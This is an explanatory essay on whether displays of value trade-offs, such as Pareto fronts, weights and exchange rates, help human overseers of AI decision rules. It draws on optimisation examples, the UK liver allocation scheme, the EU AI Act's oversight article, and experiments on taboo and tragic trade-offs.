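# Do explicit value trade-off displays help or distort human oversight of AI decisions?

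## What a trade-off display shows and what oversight needs from it

A trade-off display shows how much of one value a decision gives up to gain another. It may be a chart, a set of sliders or a single sentence with a number in it. The person who most needs it is the overseer, who has the authority to approve, change or reject an AI system's decisions, or the rule by which the system makes them. "AI" here includes the optimisation and scoring algorithms that already allocate organs, set timetables and rank applicants, because most of the evidence from real use concerns them. Researchers disagree about whether such displays improve oversight. Some have found that people understand more and choose better when they can see the trade-off, but others have found that people become hostile to anyone who openly weighs a life against an ordinary good, whatever the merits of the decision.

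In this example, which uses invented figures, a hospital wants an AI system to decide which patients get a scarce treatment. An overseer must approve one of five candidate rules for the system to follow. Two consequences matter: how many lives the rule saves a year and how large a gap in access it leaves between two groups of patients. If 70% of eligible patients in one group get the treatment and 58% in the other do, the gap is 12 percentage points. The last three columns give each rule's score, explained below, for three settings of a weight w.

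| Rule | Lives saved a year | Gap in access (points) | Score, w = 0.5 | Score, w = 1 | Score, w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 12 | 94 | 88 | 76 |
| B | 96 | 6 | 93 | 90 | 84 |
| C | 90 | 2 | 89 | 88 | 86 |
| D | 91 | 8 | 87 | 83 | 75 |
| E | 92 | 5 | 89.5 | 87 | 82 |

### Fronts, weights and the option that no weight selects

Rule D is easy to dispose of. B saves five more lives and leaves a gap two points smaller, so nobody who cares about these two values has a reason to prefer D. In the usual term, B dominates D: a dominated option is one that another option matches or beats on every value, and beats on at least one. (E dominates D as well.)

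Dominated options turn up in working software. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) describes a chat interface to the program that the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway uses to assign orders to couriers. In one session, on past data with 449 orders and 284 couriers, the program produced a plan with 285 minutes of delivery delay, 668 minutes of travel to pickups and 10 minutes of pickup delay. The previous plan had the same delivery delay and travel time but only 4 minutes of pickup delay. A manager who saw only the later plan could not have known that pickup delay could be six minutes shorter without increasing delivery delay or travel time.

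From any of the other four rules (A, B, C and E), the overseer can improve one value only by losing some of the other. These rules make up the Pareto front, the set of all options with this property. Moving from A to B loses four lives a year and narrows the gap by six points, which is about 0.67 lives per point. Moving from B to C loses another six lives a year and narrows the gap by four more points, or 1.5 lives per point. These ratios are exchange rates, which measure how much of one value a decision rule gives up for one unit of another.

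Most software needs a single number to maximise, so designers multiply each value by a weight and add the results into one score. Here the score is lives minus w times gap, where w is the weight on the gap. At w = 1, one point of gap counts for as much as one life a year. A scores 100 − 12w, B scores 96 − 6w, and C scores 90 − 2w. A therefore scores highest when w is below about 0.67, B when w is between 0.67 and 1.5, and C when w is above 1.5.

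E's score is 92 − 5w. It beats B only if the weight is above 4, because it saves four fewer lives than B and its gap is only one point smaller. It beats C only if the weight is below 0.67, so no weight makes E the winner. This happens because a mixture of B and C is better than E on both counts. If half the patients came under each rule, the hospital would save 93 lives with a gap of 4 points. *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2017) gives the general theorem that a weighted sum never selects an undominated option if some mixture of other undominated options dominates it. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) illustrates that, in engineering design, whole stretches of a front can be impossible to find with any combination of weights. If a front curves toward worse outcomes along its whole length, weights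 recover only its two ends, which is why the textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) calls the method problematic when nobody knows the front's shape beforehand.

E can sometimes be worth choosing even though a mixture of B and C beats it. A hospital may have to apply one rule to everybody, and an overseer may have a reason that no constant exchange rate expresses. Suppose the hospital's board forbids any gap above 5 points. That rules out A, B and D, and E saves two more lives a year than C. An overseer who moved a slider for w would see A, B and C in turn, reject A and B, and settle for C without learning that E existed. Displaying the front would show E as well. The live courier software at Just Eat accepts weights or a strict order of priorities but not a cap, so a manager there could not ask for the equivalent of E either.

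A second problem with sliders is that their effects come in jumps. Moving the hospital's slider anywhere between 0.7 and 1.4 changes nothing, but moving it slightly past 1.5 loses six lives. In the courier session, raising the weight on delivery delay from 0.8 to 0.9 cut that delay by 3 minutes (288 to 285) but added 35 minutes of travel to pickups (633 to 668). The change in weight alone would not have led a manager to expect that trade-off.

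### Forms of display, and who sees them

A front is the fullest form, but it still depends on choices by whoever draws it. In *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs*, Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2023) used a standard German credit data set to study a bank's lending rule. They tried about 40,800 combinations of upper and lower approval thresholds, set separately for men and women, and plotted the bank's average profit per customer against a fairness score. The score was the average benefit to whichever sex did worse, counting only people who would repay. Most of the points on the front would have lost the bank money, so they focused on the profitable ones. Among these, they looked for the point where a little more profit starts to mean giving up a lot of fairness, and suggested that the bank and the applicants' representatives might settle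 near it. The hospital's front has a similar bend at B. Hertweck and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has no principled way to choose a point on the front, so people still have to make that choice.

A slider reduces the front to a control and an outcome. A stated exchange rate reduces it further, to a sentence such as "this rule gives up two thirds of a life a year for each point of gap it closes". Such a sentence is easy to quote and to argue with, but it describes only one step along the front.

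A written statement can give as much or as little detail about a trade-off as its author chooses. The UK's National Liver Offering Scheme uses an algorithm to rank patients for each donated liver. The algorithm predicts each patient's chances of survival over five years with and without the transplant, and counts the difference as the benefit. When the scheme came up for review, the British Liver Trust, a patient charity, published an explanation for patients and their families. Its table gives reasons for and against three possible goals: treating the sickest first, getting the most years of life from each liver, or seeking the largest gain from transplant, which is the present policy. Against the present policy, the Trust notes that the sickest patients might not be chosen and would then run a higher risk of dying while they wait. Readers can see what each goal might sacrifice but not how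 much, so by the definition above the table is only half a trade-off display.

Ceyhan's interface adds conversation. The user types a request such as "find a solution between 2 and 3", a language model turns it into weights, and the screen shows those weights next to the result. In the session described above, the user asked three times for the smallest possible delivery delay, and each time the model used a weighted sum, which mixes in the other goals. The program did what the user wanted only after the user named the right method, which was to put delivery delay first and let the other goals break ties. A user who can read the weights can catch this kind of mistake, which is a fair argument for showing weights even to people who would never set one by hand.

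Who sees a trade-off display matters as much as its form. An overseer can change the rule, while patients and applicants can usually only object, appeal or press for a review. Members of the public may have no stake in a particular decision but still have a say as voters or potential organ donors. A chart that helps a hospital manager choose between rules B and C may affect the family of someone passed over by rule B very differently, so a finding about one audience does not necessarily apply to the others.

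### Accountability and calibrated approval

Displays could serve several purposes, and the studies in this field do not all measure the same one. Two belong to oversight proper.

Accountability means that one person must explain and justify a decision to another, who can question the explanation and impose consequences. At the hospital, the vendor answers to the overseer for the rule, and the overseer answers to the board, to patients and perhaps to a court. Displays are useful here because a sacrifice is hard to justify or question if nobody has stated it. But an overseer can justify a rule fully and publicly even when it is the wrong rule.

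Calibrated approval means approving decisions that meet the overseer's considered values, given the decisions' true consequences, and rejecting those that do not. Suppose that, after reflection, the overseer thinks one point of gap is worth exactly one life a year. B is then the right rule, and the overseer fails by approving A because the vendor recommended it, or by rejecting B out of disgust at seeing lives weighed against percentage points. But if somebody miscounted, and B really leaves a gap of 13 points, then A dominates B, and an overseer who read the display perfectly has still approved a rule that nobody should want.

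Trust, by contrast, is a willingness to rely on the system or the people behind it. Satisfaction is liking the outcome or the experience of using the display. Both are tempting substitutes because a questionnaire can measure either in a minute. In the case of the miscount, the overseer might report high trust and complete satisfaction. A good display might also lower trust by showing the overseer for the first time that the hospital has been using rule D.

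Even a decision to stop searching is weak evidence that someone has found the right option. Ceyhan cites Korhonen and Wallenius, who reported in 1997 that, in experiments and in practice, people working through alternatives tended to stop after a few rounds. They may have stopped because they were satisfied, because they were tired, or because they were more sensitive to what the next option would lose than to what it would gain. The option they ended on could also depend on where they had started.

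In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) call oversight effective when people can detect inaccurate or inadequate outputs and intervene appropriately. They take four conditions for an effective overseer from Sterz and colleagues: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise and reduce the risk, control over one's own conduct (not being exhausted or drunk) and the motivation to do the job properly. Trust in the system is not one of the conditions. A trade-off display can supply some of the knowledge, but it does not help an overseer who can see the front and has no power to change the rule.

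Overseers' satisfaction matters as a means to good oversight. Faas and colleagues gave four small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Frustrated people stop looking closely, so designers have good reason to measure satisfaction alongside the quality of approvals, though it would be a mistake to report one as the other.

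### The case for displays

The argument that displays help oversight has four premises, which its advocates do not always separate:

1. The trade-off is unavoidable.
2. Nobody can contest weights that stay hidden.
3. People who see the weights understand them.
4. People's reactions to the weights track the merits of the decision.

If all four are true, overseers who see the trade-off will more often approve good rules and reject bad ones, and the people affected will be able to hold the overseers accountable for their decisions.

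For options on the front, the trade-off is mathematically unavoidable. None of the hospital's five rules, for example, saves 100 lives with a gap of 2 points. But a hospital that uses rule D can switch to B and improve on both values, so an administrator would be wrong to defend D's gap as necessary to save lives. Someone also chose which five rules to display, and a different set might have included a better one. Hertweck and colleagues plotted about 40,800 lending rules and still say their chart may not show the entire front.

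Fairness in scoring is a well-known case of a real conflict that is easy to overstate. Three common definitions of a fair score cannot all hold exactly, except in special cases. The first requires scores to have the same distribution in every group. The second requires this among people with the same true outcome. The third requires a given score to mean the same probability of the outcome in every group. *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to come close to meeting all three. The method adjusts scores after a model produces them, allows small violations of each definition and searches for the best solution. In the paper's experiments, all three kinds of fairness improved together, with minimal loss of model performance. An overseer whose display offered only a choice between the definitions would have given up more than necessary.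 The premise that the values conflict holds for the options on the screen, but the argument also requires someone to have searched hard for better ones.

The best point in favour of displaying hidden weights is that leaving a weight unstated does not remove it. Hertweck and colleagues argue that people who skip a value-laden choice make it implicitly rather than staying neutral. If the hospital tells its vendor only to save as many lives as possible, it gets rule A and has in effect set w to zero.

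In a joint response, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organisations complained that the weight the UK liver scheme's score gives to its variables "is not clear". They asked for an independent review of the calculation and for its publication in a form that patients could follow. Quoting outside researchers who had modelled the algorithm's outputs, they also objected that the score favours older patients, and asked for a review of the weighting of age. People can therefore contest undisclosed weights by working backwards from outcomes, if the data exist and someone with the skill takes an interest, but secrecy makes the objection slower and more dependent on experts. The review went ahead, and NHS Blood and Transplant's *Medical Director Bulletin* reports that the committee has finished and that implementation comes next.

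The organisations also objected that the liver score counts survival for only five years, which understates the benefit to younger people. A list of weights would not have fixed this, because the designers had chosen what to measure before they weighed anything. Hertweck and colleagues count six value-laden choices behind a decision rule, among them what counts as a benefit, which groups to compare and what pattern of distribution is just. The sixth is the trade-off, and a display of the front can make it explicit while the other five stay hidden in the definitions of the axes.

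The patient organisations' main argument for openness was that it would build confidence in the scheme and in organ donation. Perhaps it would, but disclosure would still have succeeded as a means of accountability if patients had read the published weights, understood them and trusted the scheme less.

Much of the disagreement over displays is about whether people understand the weights they see and whether they react to the merits of a decision. These are empirical questions that no analysis of fronts can settle, and there are reasons to doubt that people do either. Ceyhan points out that even decision-makers who are willing to state weights find them hard to interpret, because scales and units affect what a weight does. If the hospital's gap is written as a fraction (0.12 instead of 12 points), the thresholds of 0.67 and 1.5 become 67 and 150, though no decision changes; a weight also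 depends on the range that each value covers. People may also react to the fact that values are being weighed instead of to what the weighing achieves, and experiments on sacred values have found outrage at the weighing itself. If that is common among overseers, a display could lead to worse approval decisions even when everyone who looks at it understands it.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, these include systems that score exams, sort job applications, make some decisions on access to essential services, or serve as safety components of products such as surgical robots. Under Article 14, as consolidated on the Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design such systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people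 can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

Article 14 does not mention weights, exchange rates or trade-offs. Although one could argue that correctly interpreting a ranking of patients depends on knowing the trade-offs behind it, the article requires the ability to interpret output only "as appropriate and proportionate", and a provider could plausibly comply with other aids to interpretation.

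The duty also does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026, sets a start date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by existing safety legislation (Annex I). Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their designs change significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Late technical standards were one reason for the postponement. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management.

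How an inspector would check compliance is also an open question. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address how design and context cause over-reliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to costly empirical evaluations of whether oversight works. The choice would matter for trade-off displays, because an inspector can use a checklist to confirm that the hospital's screen shows a front, but finding out whether overseers who look at it reject D requires a test that presents them with D.

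## Sacred values and the outrage that weighing them provokes

A sacred value is one that a community holds must not be compared with or traded for ordinary goods. Human life is the standard example, and love, justice and honour are others. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) points out that the term covers what a community professes, which may differ from what its members do. For example, parents who call their child's safety priceless may still buy a less safe car seat because it is cheaper.

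On this view, whether a trade-off offends people depends on the kinds of values being traded. A routine trade-off sets one ordinary good against another, as when someone pays a cleaner to gain a free afternoon. A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, as when a hospital refuses to pay for a child's transplant in order to spend the money on salaries. A tragic trade-off sets two sacred values against each other, as when two children need the only available liver.

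Just Eat's courier software makes routine trade-offs between minutes of delay and minutes of travel, and a chart of them is unlikely to upset anyone. The hospital choosing among rules A to E faces something closer to a tragic trade-off, since saving lives and treating groups equally could both be considered sacred. If the hospital's table had listed cost instead of the gap in access, the trade-off would have looked taboo.

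### Why weighing might offend in itself

People are reluctant to compare such values partly because the comparison is difficult. But shoppers make difficult comparisons every week without feeling ashamed, so Tetlock and colleagues look for a second cause. They borrow from moral philosophy the idea that some commitments partly consist in refusing to make certain comparisons, and write that "to compare is to destroy." For example, someone who works out what a friendship is worth in dollars becomes less of a friend by doing the calculation, whatever the result.

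They build the sacred-value-protection model on this idea to explain how people respond when somebody seems to threaten a sacred value. One response is moral outrage, which combines anger at the person, harsh judgement of their character and a wish to punish them. People can also feel it towards bystanders who let the offence pass. Another response is moral cleansing, in which people reaffirm their own loyalty to the value, for instance by volunteering for a cause that serves it.

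The boldest claim in the model is that merely contemplating selling a vote or letting a patient die contaminates a person, even if they go on to reject the exchange. The longer they contemplate it, the worse the contamination. If that is right, an official who considers a bad exchange at length and then turns it down still loses some standing with the public.

### What student activists would not sell

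For their first experiment, Tetlock and colleagues recruited 127 students between 1991 and 1994 from campus political groups ranging from libertarian to Marxist. The students were asked which purchases and sales they would permit and how they felt about each. Five were routine: house cleaning, a house, food, a doctor's care and a lawyer's defence. Nine were taboo, including body parts for transplant, votes, adoption rights for orphans, sex, and hiring someone to serve one's jail sentence. The outrage score combined how angry the students felt, how cruel or crazy they thought anyone who would permit the deal was, and how much they wanted to cut short a conversation about it. On a seven-point scale, it averaged 4.48 for the taboo exchanges and 2.68 for the routine ones.

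Liberals, conservatives and socialists all reacted strongly to the taboo exchanges, but libertarians showed almost no outrage. Socialists also disliked the routine exchanges more than anyone else, and liberals objected more than conservatives did to paying for doctors and lawyers.

The libertarian result calls for some caution. Only 90 of the 127 students held views consistent enough to classify, and only 12 of those were libertarians. The result also follows partly from the definition, because students counted as libertarians only if they rejected state interference in any form of consensual sex, and prostitution was one of the nine taboo items. Still, the contrast suggests that what counts as taboo varies considerably between communities. An overseer with a background in economics might see nothing wrong with a display that appals a patient's family.

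To measure moral cleansing, the researchers asked how willing the students were to help fight a (fictitious) ballot proposition that would legalise the sale of adoption rights. Half answered before they read the list of taboo exchanges and half afterwards. Willingness among liberals was 4.35 before and 5.68 after, and among conservatives 4.48 and 5.46. The order made no difference to libertarians, who thought the market was a good idea, or to socialists, who were keen to fight it either way. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the list left people feeling tainted, but concede that reading it may simply have made advocates of such markets seem a more serious political force.

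### The administrator and the child's transplant

The second experiment bears most directly on displays. Each of 228 participants read one of eight versions of a story about Robert, who directs health care management at a large hospital. In the taboo versions, Robert can pay for a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old, or spend the $1,000,000 on other needs, such as better equipment and higher salaries to attract talented doctors. In the tragic versions, there is one liver, and Robert must choose between Johnny and an equally sick six-year-old boy. Robert either finds the decision easy and makes it quickly, or finds it very difficult and makes it only after long thought. He saves Johnny in half of the versions.

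Participants rated the decision on scales such as good to bad, wise to foolish and moral to immoral. The table gives the average outrage for each version, from 1 (least) to 7 (most).

| Robert's choice | Quick and easy | Slow and difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo: saves Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Taboo: spends the money on other needs | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Tragic: saves Johnny | 4.43 | 3.05 |
| Tragic: saves the other boy | 4.31 | 3.33 |

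Long deliberation raised average outrage at the taboo trade-off from 3.23 to 4.48, but lowered outrage at the tragic trade-off from 4.37 to 3.18. Participants judged Robert most harshly (5.71) when he deliberated for a long time and then spent the money on the hospital's other needs, and least harshly (1.51) when he saved Johnny without hesitation. Tetlock and colleagues think that taking time to choose between two children looked like respect for how serious the choice was, whereas taking time to choose between a child and a sum of money looked morally suspect.

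A separate punishment score measured whether participants thought Robert should lose his job, whether they thought he deserved a penalty, and whether they would end a friendship with him. This score, too, was significantly higher when Robert agonised and chose the money than in any of the other seven versions.

Participants also offered more help to an organ-donation campaign after a taboo story (4.88) than after a tragic one (4.06). They were especially willing to help when Robert had thought for a long time about the money and then saved Johnny, though their outrage at him was mild. The researchers suggest, after the fact, that people could hardly condemn him for doing the right thing but felt uneasy at how close he had come to not doing it.

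Robert's choice affected outrage more than the time he took to make it. In the taboo versions, outrage averaged 5.41 when he chose the money and 2.45 when he saved Johnny, a difference of about three points. The difference between slow and quick decisions was 1.25. When he chose the money, the slow and quick versions (5.71 and 5.14) did not differ significantly. Most of the effect of deliberation came from the versions in which he saved Johnny, where the difference was nearly two points.

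Those two versions are the best evidence in the experiment that people object to the weighing itself, because the outcome is the same in both. Even there, the effect was modest in absolute terms. A score of 3.43 is below the midpoint of the scale and about the same as Robert received for a slow choice between two boys. When he thought hard about the money and then saved the child, he missed out on high praise but was not strongly condemned.

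### Other explanations for the anger

Robert's speed and his difficulty always changed together, so the results don't show the separate effect of each. Finding the decision hard suggests that the money tempted him, but he could have taken a long time for other reasons. A hospital might spend months on an allocation rule because it is checking survival data, without anyone feeling tempted to let a patient die.

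The Robert experiment appears to have no published direct replication. *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character* (Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro, 2012) reports the closest later test, which varied only the time taken. In it, 553 students read about Pamela, a struggling mother whose wealthy employer offers to triple her salary if she lets him adopt her son. She has reason to suspect his motives. She takes either three seconds or three days to decide, and either accepts or refuses.

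The students thought slightly better of her for a quick refusal than for a slow one (p = 0.09, short of the usual threshold), which fits the sacred-value-protection model. But when she accepted, they judged her more harshly for doing so quickly. If longer contemplation always contaminated more, they would have judged the sale after three days more harshly.

Critcher and colleagues explain both results by saying that people infer motives from how quickly someone decides. A mother who sells her son after three seconds seems to have felt little wish to protect him, while one who takes three days seems to have struggled with the decision. After they controlled for how certain Pamela appeared, her speed made no further difference to how the students judged her.

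Another experiment found the same pattern. Its 119 participants read about two men who each find a wallet full of cash. They judged a quick thief more harshly than a slow one, and judged a man who quickly handed the wallet in more favorably than one who hesitated first. A stranger's wallet is not an obvious sacred value, so some of the penalty for hesitating may have nothing to do with taboos.

This explanation also covers much of the Robert experiment. A quick decision to save Johnny shows that the money did not tempt Robert, and hesitating between two equally sick boys reveals no shameful motive. The explanation works less well when Robert chooses the money, since participants wanted to punish him more if he had agonised first. Perhaps buying hospital equipment is not plainly wrong in the way that selling a son is, so participants may have thought Robert was following a budget if he decided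 quickly and putting a price on a child's life if he decided slowly. This is a guess, and testing it would require varying speed and difficulty separately.

Besides involving different kinds of value, the taboo and tragic stories also differ in whether a death is avoidable. One boy dies in the tragic story whatever Robert does, while nobody has to die in the taboo story. Some of the outrage at Robert when he chose the money may have been anger at an avoidable death, which people could feel without thinking it wrong to weigh money against a life.

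The story gives Johnny a name, an age and an illness, but leaves out the people who would benefit from better equipment and doctors. It doesn't mention that the $1,000,000 might save one or more lives elsewhere in the hospital. If participants had learned that it would save five other patients, they would have faced a tragic trade-off, and might have respected Robert for thinking it over.

Real hospital budgets usually involve other patients, but the participants were not shown what the money would buy. The figure of 5.71 is therefore a poor guide to how people would treat an administrator who showed them. Because the participants did not know the decision's full consequences, nobody can mark their judgements as right or wrong by the standard of calibrated approval, whether or not refusing to weigh a life is ever an error.

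### When a fact about race changes the price

Tetlock and colleagues ran two other experiments that are closer to what a scoring algorithm does. They concern statistics that some people think it is wrong to use, even when they are accurate.

In one study, 330 participants played insurance agents and set the price of a fire policy for a homeowner in a high-risk area. To make a fair profit, the company needed to charge about $1,000 there and $100 in the safest area, or $430 everywhere. Some participants then learned that the high-risk area was 70% Black and the safest area 10% Black, and the researchers asked whether they wanted to change their price. Of the 52 people with the most liberal views on race, 27 lowered it, compared with 9 of 40 moderates and 2 of 48 conservatives. On average, the liberals cut their price by $190 and everyone else by $22.

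In the other experiment, 199 students judged an insurance executive who faced a similar choice. The liberals were no more likely than others to dispute the risk figures. They said using the figures would be wrong even if they were accurate and profitable.

These results are more encouraging for displays than the story of Robert. Learning who would pay more led many people to reconsider a price they had just set, and they did so because of their values, not because they misunderstood the numbers. Some may have been prompted by being asked directly whether to change the price. Still, an overseer who never saw the racial breakdown would have had no reason to reconsider. The experiment did not settle whether the liberals' lower price was better, since that depends on values.

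### Which exchanges offend most

The distinction between taboo and tragic trade-offs leaves open why some exchanges offend so much more than others. Fiske and Tetlock (1997), in *Taboo Trade-offs*, trace the offence to the kind of relationship that an exchange implies. They distinguish four:

- **Communal sharing:** members of a group give and take without keeping accounts, as in a close family.
- **Authority ranking:** people defer to those above them, as soldiers do to officers.
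- **Equality matching:** people take turns or return favours so that things even out, as in a car pool.
- **Market pricing:** people compare unlike things by prices, wages or other ratios.

People take offence when someone applies the terms of one kind of relationship to something they think belongs to another. The terms for a dinner, for example, depend on who serves it. A mother would be hurt if her son asked for the bill after Thanksgiving dinner, while a restaurant manager would object if a diner offered a hug instead of payment. A guest who has dinner at a colleague's house is expected to invite the colleague back.

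Fiske and Tetlock rank the relationships in the order listed, with communal sharing at the top. They expect moves down the list to offend more than moves up it, and longer moves more than shorter ones. Offering to buy a kidney takes something communal all the way down to the market, so it is among the most offensive. Offering an eye in exchange for a kidney goes only as far as equality matching, which most people would still find wrong but less abhorrent. A woman who asks to drive less often than the rest of her car pool because she has a Mercedes moves a single step, which is merely gauche. Treating a commercial relationship as a communal one is a move up the list and may even seem nice.

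Cultures differ over which kind of relationship governs which activity. In much of rural Burkina Faso, for example, neighbours will help cultivate a field for free but would be insulted by an offer of wages, though the same people work for wages elsewhere. Fiske and Tetlock present the ranking as a set of hypotheses and support it with examples from anthropology and some pilot data, but they do not measure outrage at each step.

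On their account, the four relationships allow different kinds of arithmetic. Communal sharing recognises only who belongs and who does not, authority ranking puts people in order, and equality matching lets people add and subtract. Only market pricing gives meaning to ratios, such as the exchange rates in trade-off displays. A display with the sentence "this rule gives up two thirds of a life a year for each point of gap it closes" therefore puts the care of the sick into the form of a price, even though it doesn't mention money.

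Under the taboo–tragic distinction, that sentence describes a tragic trade-off, and people should respect whoever thought it through. Under the relational account, they may find the ratio offensive even though there is a sacred value on both sides. The experiment with Robert cannot decide between these predictions, because in the tragic versions he thought for a long time and picked a boy without anyone calculating anything.

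### Making the choice oneself

Participants in the Robert and Pamela experiments judged someone else's decision. An overseer does the same when considering a vendor's proposal, but must also make decisions. Hanselmann and Tanner's *Taboos and conflicts in decision making* (2008) asked University of Zurich students to make the choices themselves, with 84 students in the first experiment and 130 in the second.

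In one taboo scenario, the head of a village must choose between improving flood protection after a severe flood and renovating the village square. In a tragic scenario, the head of a company can afford to improve workplace safety or environmental protection, but not both. The routine scenario is a choice between job offers. Participants rated how difficult each decision was and how bad it made them feel.

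| Average rating | Taboo | Routine | Tragic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty, first experiment (1–7) | 2.34 | 2.89 | 5.25 |
| Difficulty, second experiment (1–7) | 3.11 | 3.77 | 4.64 |
| Negative emotion, first experiment (1–7) | 3.28 | 2.90 | 4.75 |
| Negative emotion, second experiment (1–5) | 2.07 | 1.86 | 2.74 |

Taboo choices felt easier than routine ones in both experiments, while tragic choices felt hardest and most upsetting. Taboo choices also felt slightly worse than routine ones, but the difference was not statistically significant in the second experiment. Hanselmann and Tanner suggest that a sacred value works as a rule of thumb: if only one option involves it, a person can choose that option and stop thinking. They note a similar result in *What's bad is easy* (Lichtenstein, Gregory and Irwin, 2007), where people disliked questions about taboo values but found them easy to answer.

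The decisions were also easy because the options were badly matched. In the first experiment, participants favoured flood protection over the facelift almost unanimously, with an average of 1.26 on a scale where 1 meant clearly in favour. Most people would find that choice easy even if they thought flood protection merely useful. A fairer test would set a small gain in a sacred value against a very large ordinary benefit. The result also varied by topic. In the second experiment, the flood decision was only a little easier than the choice of job (3.51 against 3.77), and a taboo scenario about safety at work accounted for most of the overall difference.

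If the rule of thumb is real, it could weaken oversight even without outrage. An overseer who sees a chart of lives against money may pick the point with the most lives without noticing that the last life costs fifty times as much as the one before it, or that the money would otherwise have paid for other patients' care. The decision would feel easy, and the overseer might report great confidence in it. A chart of lives against fair access should slow the same person down, but also cause some distress.

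### What a display gives away

None of these experiments involved a trade-off display, so applying their results to displays is an inference. The researchers told participants how Robert had reached his decision. Outside the laboratory, people seldom know what an official considered and rejected unless a document or display reveals it. A published front or set of sliders is evidence that somebody compared the two values, and probably that they considered several rates of exchange between them.

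If people respond to that evidence as they did to Robert's deliberation, a display's effect should depend on whether the trade-off looks taboo or tragic. A chart of lives against money should make people angrier at whoever drew it, and perhaps at the overseer who approved it without protest. A chart of lives against lives should reassure them that someone took the decision seriously. Often the designer can choose which chart to draw. If the money saved on transplants would pay for dialysis, the hospital can accurately label the second axis in either dollars or dialysis patients kept alive. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once someone redescribes it as routine or tragic.

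The experiment with Robert also hints that if a hospital displays what looks like a taboo trade-off, outrage might increase most over rules that people would otherwise have readily approved. When Robert chose the money, participants were angry however he had reached the decision, and evidence of long deliberation added little to their outrage. When he saved the child, the same evidence more than doubled their outrage, from 1.51 to 3.43.

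## Whether refusing to weigh a sacred value is a mistake

Suppose an overseer sees a chart showing how a decision rule trades lives against money, is appalled, and rejects the rule. The chart has distorted oversight only if the overseer was wrong to reject the rule for making that trade-off. If some things should not be weighed, the chart helped by revealing that they were being weighed. Defenders of cost-benefit analysis tend to think that refusing to weigh such things is an error, but several philosophers have argued that it need not be.

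### Nine lives for the same money

The case against refusing starts from scarcity. A health authority cannot pay for everything, so it funds some treatments and turns others down. If it funds a treatment that saves a life for $300,000 and refuses one that would save a life for $500,000, it behaves as though a life were worth something between the two, even if nobody there has ever thought so. Unless someone works out the figure, nobody can check that every department is using the same one.

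Suppose one programme saves a life for every $1 million it spends, and another could save a life for every extra $100,000. Moving $1 million from the first to the second would lose one life and save ten, so nine more people would live for the same total spending. On this argument, officials who refuse to put a figure on life out of respect for it are letting nine people die.

The example is strong partly because it does not require a price on life. The authority spends the same amount before and after, and the old budget is worse because it saves one life instead of ten. Someone who believes that no sum of money equals a life can still move the money. The authority needs a price only when it decides how large the whole budget should be, for instance when another $1 million for health would have to come from schools. In this example, the authority can therefore refuse to price a life without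 wasting lives, as long as it still compares what its programmes achieve.

The example assumes that every life counts the same and that nothing else matters. But the hospital may have already promised to treat the people in the first programme, and may therefore owe them something it does not owe strangers. That is a respectable reason, but anyone who gives it has to explain why the promise justifies nine deaths. Nobody would have asked for that explanation if the two costs had stayed hidden.

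### Values with no exact rate between them

The inference from consistent choices to an exchange rate is weaker than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls two options incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it does not seem to be.

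The same can happen with the hospital's rules. At a weight of 1, A and C tie, because A saves ten more lives a year but leaves a gap ten points wider. An overseer may find neither rule better and yet doubt that saving one more life a year would make A better. In that case, no single weight represents the overseer's view.

Philosophers disagree about why some options are hard to compare. Some think "better" is vague, like "bald", and has borderline cases. Ruth Chang thinks the options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Others think one option is better but we don't know which. All three explanations suggest that a display should let people mark a range of acceptable weights instead of forcing them to choose a single weight.

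People can choose sensibly without a complete ranking. On one account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to the economist Amartya Sen, it is enough to pick an option that is no worse than the others. But a series of such choices can leave someone worse off, even if each is permissible. Someone could swap the legal career for a musical one, then swap that for a legal career slightly worse than the first. John Broome replies that this is not irrational if the person has disowned the earlier choice, and that the puzzle arises only for someone who endorses both choices at once. His reply does not help the health authority, because it approves both programmes in the same budget. An overseer can cite incommensurability as a reason for not naming an exact rate, but not as a reason for approving two decisions that conflict.

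Raz also made the bolder claim that refusing certain trades is part of what it is to have some goods. People are indignant if someone offers them money to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thought this indignation expresses a belief that companionship and money cannot be compared, and that only people with this belief are capable of companionship. Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, points out that a person can think a friendship worth more than a dollar and still be a good friend. She adds that if friendship and money cannot be compared, neither ranks above the other, so the belief cannot express a higher regard for friendship. This second point is hard to answer. The indignation makes better sense if people think friendship is far more valuable than money.

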